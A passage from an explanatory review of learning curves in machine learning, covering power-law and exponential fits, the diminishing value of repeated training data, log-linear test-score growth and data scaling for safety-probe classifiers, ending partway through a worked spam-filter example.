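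Detecting a connection is not the same as using it well. The derivation assumes that once a model has enough data to detect connections at some distance, it quickly learns to make good predictions from them. If the error from poor use of the available context falls as n^(−δ), the excess loss falls as

n^(−min(δ, γ/(2β))),

so the text alone determines the exponent only if δ is the larger of the two.

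Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens. They estimated how fast the remaining error fell, using only training sets at least ten times larger than the model needed to detect the connections. In every case, it fell faster than n^(−0.185).

Cagnetta and colleagues don't expect this to hold for every learner. A program that predicts by looking up earlier occurrences of the same context would learn slowly, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. They expect kernel methods and shallow networks to have a similar problem. They also suggest that some other kind of learner might achieve a larger exponent than transformers, because convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, did better on a simple artificial language than the theory allows.

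In these experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens. The largest language models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of more than 100,000, and nobody knows whether the theory still holds at that scale.

### Power laws from random walks

Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They generated a network of 8,192 nodes with about 53,000 links placed at random. A walker moved through the network, at each step choosing one of the current node's neighbours with equal probability. A two-layer transformer saw the sequence of visited nodes, 50 at a time, and learned to predict the next one.

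These sequences have no long tail. Nodes have about 13 neighbours on average, and few have many more or fewer, so the walker visits them about equally often. The correlation between two positions in a walk falls exponentially with the distance between them. A longer context doesn't help to predict the next node, which depends only on the current one.

The loss still followed a power law with a floor, and the exponent was 0.75. For comparison, Barkeshli and colleagues calculated the learning curve of a program that simply counts how often each node follows each other node. Its excess loss is

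(2 × links − nodes) / (2n),

which is about 49,000/n nats for this graph. This is the k/(2n) law again, with one parameter for each probability that the program has to estimate. A learner that knew in advance that all neighbours are equally likely could do even better. Each of the roughly 107,000 possible steps is equally common, and the learner would only have to see each one once, so its excess loss would eventually fall exponentially, as in the coverage model with equally common situations. The transformer's exponent of 0.75 is therefore a property of how it learns, at least over this range of n, and does not come from a long tail in the data.

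Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data more like language. They varied the size and structure of the graph, and generated text in which each word depends only on the one before it, with probabilities taken from web pages. They also trained on text written by very small language models and on the web pages themselves. For each case, they fitted the loss as a function of n with a power law and with an exponential, each with a floor and three adjustable constants. The last column gives the mean squared error of the exponential divided by that of the power law.

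| Training data | Exponent in n | Advantage of the power law |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.68 | 58 times |
| Random graph, 8,192 nodes | 0.75 | 24 times |
| Same graph, unequal probabilities | 0.74 | 41 times |
| Graph with a few highly connected nodes | 0.74 | 38 times |
| Random graph, 50,000 nodes | 1.36 | 8 times |
| Text from word pairs | 0.55 | 390 times |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 60 times |
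| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 24 times |
| Web pages | 0.41 | 15 times |

Barkeshli and colleagues describe the advantage as 50 to 100 times in all cases, but the average errors they report give a wider range, from about 6 times for a four-layer model on web pages to 390 times for word pairs. Either way, an ordinary saturating exponential fits much worse. Barkeshli and colleagues did not try a stretched exponential or a mixture of exponentials.

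The graph with a few highly connected nodes has a power law in its structure, but its learning-curve exponent is almost the same as that of the random graph of equal size. The exponent depended more on the size of the graph. The exponent of 1.36 on the largest graph varied considerably between models, and it implies faster improvement than counting, so it may describe only a steep early part of the curve. The random-graph results also depended on a careful search for the best learning rate, and most of the fitted exponents changed with the range of data included in the fit.

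### Do the two findings conflict?

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues requires power laws in the text, while Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws without them. These results are compatible if a power law in the loss can have more than one cause, and the formula with δ allows for both. On a random walk, the transformer gains nothing from a longer context, so all of its excess loss comes from imperfect use of the current node. The exponents on random graphs therefore estimate δ for this simple task. They are well above the 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for text, as the assumption of fast learning requires.

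The two studies differ on real text. Barkeshli and colleagues found exponents of about 0.4 to 0.5 for two-layer transformers on web pages, two to four times those for TinyStories and WikiText. Much of this difference could arise because Barkeshli and colleagues included the floor in their fits. Their models also had a context of at most 100 tokens. Once such a model can use its whole context, the only error left to reduce comes from using that context imperfectly. This error falls faster, so the exponent should rise. A fairer comparison would measure γ and β on the same web pages and treat the floor in the same way.

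We can therefore infer little about the data from a power law alone. We would expect an exponent near 1 from a small model with plenty of examples, but a much smaller exponent could come from either a long tail in the data or the way the model is trained.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponent does come from training in large language models. A model uses a function called softmax to turn its raw scores into probabilities. As its predictions become more confident, the corrections it receives at each step shrink, and this makes the excess loss fall in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time, whatever the details of the data. They measure training time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In a single pass through the text, this sum grows roughly in proportion to n, so the exponent in n should also be about 1/3. They fitted four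 Pythia models and found training-time exponents between 0.31 and 0.37. The two fits to the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, which lie on either side of 1/3.

Liu and Gore suggest that the smaller exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues describe an earlier stage of training, when predictions are still spread over many tokens and the statistics of the text matter more. Liu and Gore's theory does not cover the random walks well, because a model can never predict a walker's next step very confidently when 13 steps are equally likely. Unlike the other accounts, their theory implies that if the number of training steps limits the loss, a developer with a large and varied collection of text could keep lowering the loss by training on the same text again.

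## What happens to the curve when data are repeated?

For the first few passes, training on the same text again is nearly as good as training on new text, but after that each pass helps less. Repeating data to lower the loss, as Liu and Gore suggest, therefore works only up to a point. In this section, the amount of distinct text is fixed, and the horizontal axis is the number of passes over it (epochs).

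A language model can learn from a second pass over the same text, whereas an ideal learner would learn everything on the first. The model adjusts its weights only slightly after each batch, so it still has much to learn from the text on the next pass. If it learns the same fraction of what remains on each pass, the gains shrink exponentially and their total approaches a fixed limit. With new text, there is no such limit, and the loss keeps following its power law.

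### How much is a repeated token worth?

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for over a thousand passes over the data. Several later studies start from their formula for the value of repetition, which first appeared in a 2023 preprint.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) derives the formula from the assumption that each pass loses a fixed fraction δ of the value of the pass before. If the text has U unique tokens, r passes are then worth as much as

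U · (1 − (1 − δ)^r) / δ

new tokens, which stays below U/δ however large r becomes. Muennighoff and colleagues use a smooth approximation to this sum,

effective tokens = U · (1 + s · (1 − exp(−(r − 1)/s))),

where s = (1 − δ)/δ. They then put the effective tokens in place of n in a power law with a floor. Their fit gave s = 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. They describe s as roughly a half-life, but a pass loses half its value after about 11 repetitions, and after 15.4 it is worth 37% as much as new text.

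The table applies their fitted constants to a collection of 100 billion unique tokens. The last two columns show the part of the loss, in nats, that comes from limited data.

| Passes | Effective tokens | Value of the last pass | Loss from limited data | Same number of tokens, all new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100% | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| 4 | 373 billion | 85% | 0.124 | 0.120 |
| 16 | 1,059 billion | 39% | 0.085 | 0.074 |
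| 40 | 1,518 billion | 8% | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| No limit | 1,640 billion | 0% | 0.073 | 0 |

Repeating the text forever is equivalent to reading 16.4 times as much text once. Close to this ceiling, the loss exceeds its limit in proportion to the shortfall in effective tokens, so with more passes the loss also approaches its limit as a saturating exponential. Collecting more text lowers the limit itself, which follows a power law in U.

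The first rows of the table agree well with the experiments. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also trained 2.8-billion-parameter models on 55 billion tokens each, counting repeats, and tested them on 19 language tasks, with random guessing scored as zero. The average score was 20.9% with one pass over the data, 20.6% with four, 19.2% with 14 and 14.1% with 44.

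### InfoLaw: a fixed amount in each document

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, apply the same idea to single documents. They suppose that a document holds an amount of information I, and that a model reading it for the t-th time gains

I · λ · exp(−λ·t),

where the rate λ depends on the size of the model. Treating t as continuous and adding up the gains from r readings gives

I · (1 − exp(−λ·r)),

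which approaches I. Each further reading adds exp(−λ) times as much as the one before, so this is the same geometric series as before, with δ = 1 − exp(−λ).

This version did not fit runs with different token budgets, so Liu and colleagues slowed the decay in longer runs. If K is the total number of training tokens, the information gained from one document becomes

I · log K · (1 − exp(−λ·r / log K)).

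The first few readings still add about λ·I each, but the ceiling is now I·log K, so a document no longer holds a fixed amount. Increasing the training set from 100 billion to a trillion tokens raises every document's ceiling by 9%, which is hard to understand as a property of the document.

The formula also takes account of quality. Liu and colleagues scored web pages with two automatic classifiers and sorted them into six buckets, from the best 5% to the worst 20%. Bucket d contributes U_d unique tokens, the model reads each of them r_d times on average, and f_d is the information per token. The total is

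info = sum over d of f_d · U_d · log K · (1 − exp(−λ·r_d / log K)),

and the final loss is a power law in this total:

loss = 3.74 · info^(−0.0441).

In the fit, each bucket has 60% less information per token than the one before it. Repeating the best pages is therefore worthwhile at first, but after enough passes, new pages from the second bucket add more.

The rate λ rises with the logarithm of the model's computation per token, a measure of its size. A larger model learns more from its first pass over a document and has less left to learn from repeats, so it needs more varied data. For 300 billion training tokens drawn from a source of 500 billion, the best mixture for a model with 1.2 billion parameters takes 76% of its tokens from the top bucket, or about nine passes over those pages. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the best share is 55%, or between six and seven passes.

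Liu and colleagues fitted the formula to 27 runs, covering three mixtures and nine model sizes from 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The most selective mixture took 80% of its tokens from the top bucket and repeated them 16 times. The researchers first searched for the values of λ and f_d that best ranked the runs by their loss on five standard tests, then fitted the power law.

They tested the formula on new mixtures and on models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens. The predicted loss was wrong by 0.15% on average and by 0.96% at most. Doubling the information lowers the loss by only 3%, so an error of 0.15% in the loss corresponds to an error of about 3.5% in the information, and one of 0.96% to more than 20%. Across 25 random mixtures at a single model size, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, which is useful for choosing a mixture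 but far from exact.

On RefinedWeb, another collection of web pages, the average error was 0.24%, although Liu and colleagues refitted λ for each model size there. When they trained models for much longer relative to their size, the results fell on a nearly parallel line with a different intercept. The loss therefore depends on more than the total information, and they have no theoretical explanation for the shift.

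"Information" means something different in InfoLaw than it does for an ideal learner, who gains less and less from new independent examples. In InfoLaw, every new document of the same quality and length adds about the same amount of information, and the diminishing returns on new text come from the power law. That power law has no floor, which probably makes its exponent too small.

### Is the decay really exponential?

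The experiments show clearly that later passes help less than earlier ones, but the exponential form of the decline is mostly a modelling choice. Muennighoff and colleagues compared several versions of their formula, nearly all with exponential decay. The one real alternative, which shrank the exponents of the power law with every repetition, predicted that returns would diminish too slowly. Liu and colleagues varied how the decay depends on model size and token budget, but they report no test of another form of decay.

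A slower decay would be hard to rule out with a few passes. Suppose the value of each pass fell as 1/(1 + (r − 1)/11). The effective amount of data would then be

U · (1 + 11 · ln(1 + (r − 1)/11)).

Up to 16 passes, the slower decay gives an effective amount of data within about 3% of what the exponential formula gives with s = 15.4. For 100 billion unique tokens, the predicted losses differ by about 0.001 nats. By 40 passes, the slower decay gives 17.7 times the unique text instead of 15.2, and this amount grows without limit as passes are added.

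After many passes, the model also starts to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 passes, where their formula greatly underestimated the final loss. In some smaller models, the loss rose at around 200 passes and then fell again. They removed most such runs from the fit, arguing that a developer would stop training earlier.

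Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the harm in the formula. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes over web text. In their simplest version, repeated tokens count in full but come with a separate penalty:

loss = floor + A·P^(−α) + B·(U·r)^(−β) + q·(r − 1)·P/U.

P is the number of parameters, and q measures how strongly the model overfits. The penalty grows with each repetition and is larger for big models and small collections of text.

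Among the 81 runs with repeated data, the exponential formula explained 58% of the variation in loss and the penalty formula explained 95%. A version with three more constants, in which the harm grows faster than the number of repetitions, explained 99%. Lovelace and colleagues also refitted the formulas to Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, which were not used to design the penalty. On those runs, the three formulas explained 84%, 94% and 96% of the variation, in the same order.

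For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the most detailed version predicts the lowest loss after about eight passes. It predicts that the loss after sixteen passes would be about 0.2 nats higher than after eight, whereas the exponential formula predicts a small improvement.

The two formulas also lead to different decisions. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations, the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the detailed penalty formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one's loss was 0.09 nats lower.

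This is strong evidence against a formula that contains only exponential saturation. It is weaker evidence about how the benefit of each pass declines, because Lovelace and colleagues did not combine their penalty with any decay in the value of repeated tokens. Their formula puts no ceiling on the benefit, and the penalty alone eventually stops the improvement.

### What delays saturation?

Stronger regularisation makes repetition more useful. Weight decay, a common form of regularisation, pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times the standard setting, which lowered the penalty coefficient q by about 70%. In the exponential formula, s rose from 7.8 to 14.0. With the stronger weight decay, that formula explained 95% of the variation among runs with repetition, so it had probably failed earlier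 mainly because of overfitting.

Strong weight decay raised the loss of models that saw their text only once, so it helps only when there is enough computing power for many passes or for a large model. With 250 million unique tokens, it was predicted to start helping at about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, the best configuration with strong weight decay had a loss 0.13 nats lower than the best one with the standard setting.

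Sparsity can help too. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied networks in which a fixed share of the weights is zero at any time. During training, they repeatedly removed the smallest active weights and activated others at random, which spreads the learning over more weights. Across 500 runs with up to 16 passes, s rose from 4.4 for ordinary networks to about 6.9 for networks with half their weights at zero. After 16 passes, the effective data would be 7.1 times the unique text for these sparse networks, compared with 5.3 times for ordinary ones.

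The fitted constant peaks when about two thirds of the weights are zero. An appendix lists the constants for data and model size in the opposite order, which would make the starting value 11.1 instead of 4.4, but either way the constant is 57% above its starting value when half the weights are zero. Wu and colleagues took the exponential form from Muennighoff and colleagues and call their own law phenomenological, meaning they chose it because it fits and is easy to interpret.

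The fitted constants vary widely between studies:

| Runs | s | Ceiling, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, published fit | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, refitted by Lovelace and colleagues | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, standard weight decay | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, ordinary networks | 4.4 | 5.4 |
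| Wu and colleagues, half the weights zero | 6.9 | 7.9 |

The first two rows rely largely on the same runs. They differ in which runs the fit included and in the underlying power law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from another study's results. Some of the other differences probably come from overfitting. The exponential formula cannot represent a rising loss, so the fit lowers s instead. A rule such as "16 passes are useful" therefore applies at best to one combination of model, text and training settings.

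### When the model has already had a long training

New text can also improve a model less if the model has already trained for a long time. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments with two stages of training. In the first stage, they trained a model on general web text. In the second, they either trained it on computer code or mathematics, or enlarged it, for example by copying its layers, and then trained it on more web text.

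If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tokens in the two stages, the loss after the second stage was close to

loss = floor + A · n₁^(−a) · n₂^(−(b − c·log n₁)).

A longer first stage gives the second a better start, because n₁^(−a) is smaller. But each tenfold increase in n₁ also lowers the exponent on n₂ by a fixed amount. Liew and Kato mention 10^17 first-stage tokens as an example of where the exponent might reach zero, though they expect the formula to fail well before that. In that example, going from 10 billion to 100 billion first-stage tokens would lower the exponent by a seventh.

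Unlike the studies of repetition, this one tested its central assumption, by comparing Liew and Kato's formula with three others in which the second-stage exponent does not depend on n₁. Their formula had the lowest error in all eight settings when predicting each run from the others. For a model whose number of layers had been doubled, their formula's typical error was 0.0028, compared with 0.0077 for the best alternative.

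"Saturation" has a weaker meaning here, since the curve remains a power law and has no new ceiling. The formula implies that a model with less first-stage training should eventually overtake one with more. Liew and Kato looked for this in a small model trained on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but random variation between runs was too large to tell whether it happened. They found that a billion-parameter model trained from scratch eventually did better than one grown from a model half its size. Reused models with longer first stages also had larger gradients in the second stage, which suggests that they were harder to train further.

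### Copies, near-duplicates and redundant new text

The formulas above describe passes over exact copies of the training examples. Suppose a help-desk program has already trained on an employee's email asking how to reset a password. Training on the same email again would be exact repetition, unlike training on a colleague's version with a different greeting or on a question about passwords that someone else wrote in their own words.

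Near-duplicates make a collection look larger than it is. If every document in a collection of 100 billion tokens appears in two almost identical versions, the collection contains only about 50 billion tokens of distinct text, and the model reads that text about 32 times in 16 passes. With s = 15.4, the effective amount of data would be about 720 billion tokens instead of 1,059 billion. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates before their experiments, which reduced their web text from 15 trillion tokens to 3.7 trillion.

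In one direct test, the remaining duplicates had little effect on the best number of passes. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 146-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens of ordinary web text, and another on 100 million tokens from a more strictly deduplicated version. The second model had a higher loss on ordinary web text, but of the numbers of passes they tried, 59 was the best for both.

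A new question about passwords is an independent example, even if the program learns very little from it. The ordinary learning curve already includes its low value, so treating it as a repetition would count the same diminishing returns twice. New text of a different kind can be more useful than further repetition. When Muennighoff and colleagues had too little English text for a training run of 84 billion tokens, they could use Python code for up to half of the tokens without lowering the average score on language tasks.

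## Why do test scores often rise in a straight line with the logarithm of data?

People who pay for data usually care more about test scores, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, than about loss. Many studies have found that these scores grow log-linearly, rising by about the same amount with every doubling of the data. This can't continue forever, but most of these studies cover a limited range of n, where both power laws and S-shaped curves look almost straight on a logarithmic axis.

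### From 10 million to 300 million images

The best-known early example is Google's *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), in which Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used 300 million web images. Software had labelled the images with 18,291 categories, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. They trained an image network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these images, with about four passes over each set, and then fine-tuned it for other tasks. On COCO, a standard test of finding objects in photographs, the network scored 31.9 out of 100 after 30 million images and 36.8 after 300 million, a gain of about 1.5 points per doubling. Scores for marking the outlines of objects also rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the data.

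The slope depended on the network as well as the data. Pretraining on the full collection instead of about a million images added 3 points for a network with 152 layers but only 1.9 for one with 50. In an earlier study, detection scores had leveled off at 100 million images, and Sun and colleagues suspected that the networks in that study were too small. Sun and colleagues also used training settings developed for a million images, so they expect their results to understate the value of the data.

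*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) mentions a second study, based on Instagram photographs, that also found logarithmic growth. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that training on nearly 3 billion images produced a better model than training on 300 million.

### Common and rare concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as a species of snake, appeared in both an image and its caption. The images came from five collections, ranging in size from 3 million to 400 million images. They then tested 34 models "zero-shot", meaning without further training for the test. The average score on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its count, though in some cases it dipped slightly for the most common concepts. The line remained after they removed the 50 million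 training images most similar to the test images.

This is weaker evidence about learning curves than the title suggests. The horizontal axis shows the number of examples of one concept, and all the points for a model come from a single training run, so the line compares common concepts with rare ones. Doubling the dataset would double the number of examples of every concept, but accuracy would rise along the same line only if models recognise common concepts better because there are more examples of them. Some common concepts may be easier to recognise for other reasons.

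### Log-linear growth in 2026

Several recent cases come from robotics. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video of people using their hands, filmed from the wearer's viewpoint. The error in predicting hand movements followed

loss = 0.024 − 0.003 · ln(thousands of hours)

with an R² of 0.998. (The paper gives the unit as hours, but the loss would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours.) After fine-tuning on a robot, the average task-completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71 over the same range.

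Zheng and colleagues report "no evidence of diminishing returns", but this is true only for each doubling of the data. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 hours of video lowered the loss by about 0.002. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowered it by about the same amount but took ten times as much additional video. *Motus2* (2026) reports a similar line between 2,000 and 20,000 hours of video from stereo cameras.

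In *ACE-Brain-0.6*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to locate things in images. As the training set grew from 260,000 to 1.55 million examples, the model's average score on seven tests rose from 69.3 to 75.4, or 2.4 points per doubling. Each new version of the training set also added new kinds of task or image. In a control run that only doubled the existing sources, the score rose by less than one point, so most of the slope seems to come from the added variety.

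Other curves flatten even on a logarithmic axis. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a language model's score rose from 16.0 with 100 examples to 20.2 with 1,000, but only to 22.8 with 9,625. What researchers call a curve can also depend on which formula they choose to fit. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (2026) describes its results between 37,000 and 240,000 examples as a power law, although that range is about as narrow as that of Wang and colleagues.

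### A shallow power law is almost straight

Suppose the excess error is a power law with exponent α, and equals E₀ at a size n₀ in the middle of the measured range. At any other size,

excess = E₀ · exp(−α·x) = E₀ · (1 − α·x + (α·x)²/2 − …), where x = ln(n/n₀).

The first two terms form a straight line in ln n. The third term bends the line, but only slightly when α·x is small. With α = 0.1 and a hundredfold range of n, α·x is never larger than 0.23. If E₀ is 0.30, the excess error falls from 0.378 to 0.238 over this range, and the best straight line is never more than 0.4 percentage points off. That is less than the variation of about 1.5 points that chance alone causes on a test with 1,000 questions.

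The exponent α also determines how soon the bend becomes visible. Each tenfold increase in n brings 10^(−α) times the gain of the previous one, which is 79% when α is 0.1 and 32% when α is 0.5. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the second increase, also nearly tenfold, brought 62% of the gain of the first, consistent with an α of about 0.2.

Data that fit a logarithmic line very well may therefore follow a power law. A power law with exponent 0.16 and no floor stays within 1.4% of the line fitted by Zheng and colleagues at all five of their data sizes. The two formulas differ noticeably only far outside the measured range. At 3 million hours, the line predicts a loss of zero and the power law predicts 0.007.

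### Accuracy as an S-shaped function of loss

A score can also rise in a straight line while the loss does not. On a multiple-choice test, a language model with a high loss guesses, and one with a low enough loss gets nearly everything right. Researchers often describe the transition with a logistic function:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + exp(k · (loss − L₀))).

Here b is the accuracy from guessing, a is the largest possible gain, L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain, and k sets how sharp the transition is.

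The table combines this with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss of a very large model. The test is invented, with four options per question, L₀ = 1.9 and k = 6.

| Training tokens | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.93 | 25% |
| 10 billion | 2.34 | 30% |
| 100 billion | 2.03 | 48% |
| 1 trillion | 1.87 | 66% |
| 10 trillion | 1.78 | 75% |

Between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens, each tenfold increase in data raises accuracy by 18 points, although the second increase lowers the loss only half as much as the first. The second increase raises accuracy just as much because it brings the loss into the range where accuracy is most sensitive to it. Extending the straight line to 10 trillion tokens gives an accuracy of 84%, but the model could reach only 83% even with unlimited data.

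Real tests follow these simple rules less reliably. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that only 39% closely fitted a linear trend between loss and a suitably transformed score. Small changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

### The function D/(D + D₀)

The third explanation needs no loss at all. Suppose the score rises from its starting value to its ceiling as

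score = start + (ceiling − start) · D/(D + D₀),

where D is the number of training examples, called n elsewhere, and D₀ is the number that brings half of the possible gain. The width of the remaining interval in the high-low game follows the same pattern with D₀ = 2.

When D is much smaller than D₀, the fraction is close to D/D₀, which is linear growth. When D is much larger, the share of the gain still missing is D₀/(D + D₀), or roughly D₀/D, so the score approaches its ceiling at the 1/n rate. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by D gives

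1 / (1 + exp(−ln(D/D₀))),

which is a logistic curve in ln D. The table compares it with a straight line in D that has the same initial slope, and with a straight line in log D through the values at D₀/3 and 3D₀.

| Examples | Share of gain reached | Line in D | Line in log D | Value of next example, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₀/10 | 9% | 10% | −2% | 83% |
| D₀/3 | 25% | 33% | 25% | 56% |
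| D₀ | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 3D₀ | 75% | 300% | 75% | 6% |
| 10D₀ | 91% | 1,000% | 102% | 0.8% |

Between D₀/3 and 3D₀, the logarithmic line stays within one percentage point of the curve. A study that covered this ninefold range would report log-linear growth, even though an additional example at the end of the range raises the score only a ninth as much as one at the beginning. Other S-shaped curves, including the saturating exponential, are also nearly straight in the middle when plotted on a logarithmic data axis.

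### Six formulas for safety probes

An experiment with a much wider range of data sizes can tell these shapes apart. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag things such as harmful requests. They built six data sets with up to a million labelled examples each. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decided the label, such as a true statement and a false one. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using ten amounts of data from 32 to a million labels.

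Error here is 1 minus the AUROC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random harmful example higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. The study fitted six formulas for how the error falls from 0.5 to its floor as labels are added. It did this in ten settings: true and false statements in five families of models, and the other five tasks in one family. The table gives the typical difference between formula and measurement in the median setting, and counts wins only among the four formulas with one constant per model.

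| Formula for the share of the gain reached | Constants | Typical difference | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/(D + D₀) | 1 | 0.018 | 9 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.030 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1 | 0.034 | 0 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 0.068 | 0 |
| D^g/(D^g + D₀^g) | 2 | 0.010 | – |
| Stretched exponential | 2 | 0.017 | – |

The exponential fit best only on sycophancy, a test of whether the model's reply agrees with a user's false claim. The logarithm fit worst by far, partly because Wu and Wei's version has to keep rising until exactly a million labels, while many probes levelled off much earlier. For true and false statements, D₀ was about 8,200 labels for the smallest model in one family and 240 for the largest. The experiment therefore covered nearly the whole S-shaped curve, not just its middle.

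The formula with the extra constant g is the MMF formula that did well in the first Learning Curves Database. It also fit these probes better than the stretched exponential, so a power law describes their approach to the floor better than an exponential does. However, the exponent was not always 1. With one value of g for all model sizes, the best fit ranged from 0.37 for harmful requests hidden in documents to 1.33 for sycophancy.

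The comparison used only one of the two kinds of probe that Wu and Wei studied, and it tested each formula on the same points used to fit it. The floors also came from a separate formula for model size, rather than being fitted as part of each formula.

### Is any score proportional to n?

The probe results also show why linear growth is hard to observe. For the smallest model, D/(D + D₀) is nearly linear up to about 820 labels, but over that range the AUROC rises only from 0.50 to about 0.53, and the fitted curves typically miss the measurements by 0.017. Growth in the coverage model is also linear only at the start, when the learner has barely begun to improve.

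In *Dataset Growth*, Qin, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to match images with captions, using 0.40, 0.68 and 1.35 million selected pairs. On a test without fine-tuning, it ranked a correct caption first for 37.1%, 41.1% and 47.7% of images. The gain per additional 100,000 pairs fell from 1.4 to 1.0 points, so growth was slower than linear, but the gain per doubling rose from 5.2 to 6.7 points, so it was faster than log-linear. When the model had to find the image for a caption, growth was slightly slower than log-linear. Three points over a 3.4-fold range of data are too few to establish which curve the scores follow.

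Equal steps in n make linear growth easier to detect. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) used them for robot hands, adding about 1,958 hours of human video at a time, up to 7,831 hours, while keeping the number of training steps fixed. Success rates rose with every addition, and the first brought substantial gains, but the study doesn't fit a formula to the results. With 20 trials on each of four tasks, chance alone would move the average success rate by around five points, enough to hide a moderate bend in the curve.

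### Pass or fail

The scoring rule can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model passes only if it gets all of them right. Suppose also that its error rate on each step falls with the number of training examples as a power law with exponent 0.5, and that mistakes on different steps are independent.

| Training examples | Error per step | Passes |
|---|---|---|
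| 100 | 63% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 6.3% | 27% |
| 100,000 | 2.0% | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6% | 88% |

Every tenfold increase in examples removes 68% of the errors. But counting only passes would show almost no progress up to 1,000 examples, then a rapid rise, then saturation. Partial credit makes the steadier improvement visible. For example, Zheng and colleagues gave a robot points for each stage of moving liquid with a syringe, and also recorded whether it completed the whole task.

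A strict tolerance has a similar effect. A robot that misses a hole by two millimetres fails, as does one that misses by ten, so a large improvement in its aim may not show up in the success rate. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) found that failure rates on three simple robot tasks fell as a power law in n, but that the data needed for a given success rate depended strongly on the required precision.

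Progress can also be hard to see when scores are near their ceiling. In Wu and Wei's largest family of models, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.94 as model size increased, and the curve appeared to level off. Over the same range, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.056, close to a straight line on log-log axes.

### When to model the loss and when the score

Loss is usually better than a test score for finding the shape of a curve or forecasting from small experiments. It changes even when every answer is still wrong, and it measures each test case by degree instead of as simply right or wrong. While a score is still at the level of guessing, it is almost useless for predicting when it will start to rise.

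It is better to extrapolate the score than the loss when a decision depends on the score and the score has already started to change. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested how well loss predicts the accuracy of language models on 66 tasks later in training. Even when given the true future loss, the logistic formula was off by 3.56 percentage points on average. A neural network given only the beginning of each accuracy curve, and no losses, did better on nine of ten standard benchmarks. A version that also used the language model's probabilities for individual tokens reduced the average error to 1.99 points. Two models can have the same average loss and be good at different things, and accuracy on some tasks levels off or gets worse while the average loss improves. The study made predictions over training time, but the same problem arises when n varies.

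*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) models benchmark accuracy directly as a function of training computation, without using the loss, and finds that accuracy is predictable.

Measuring the score matters most when the training objective differs from the final use. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, trained models to predict the later behaviour of users of the payment app Alipay from their purchase histories. Gains on practical tasks levelled off beyond about 30 million users and 60 days of history, because most additional records repeated familiar habits. Doubling the model from 0.2 to 0.4 billion parameters let it fit more of these repetitive details but hardly changed its accuracy on the practical tasks.

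## How can the shapes be told apart on real data?

Suppose a spam filter's test error is 0.30 after 1,000 emails, 0.25 after 2,000 and 0.2125 after 4,000. A power law with a floor and a saturating exponential can both fit these three points exactly, but they give different predictions of how much further the error would fall with more emails.

On a power law, every doubling multiplies the excess error by the same factor, so

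(0.25 − floor)² = (0.30 − floor) · (0.2125 − floor).

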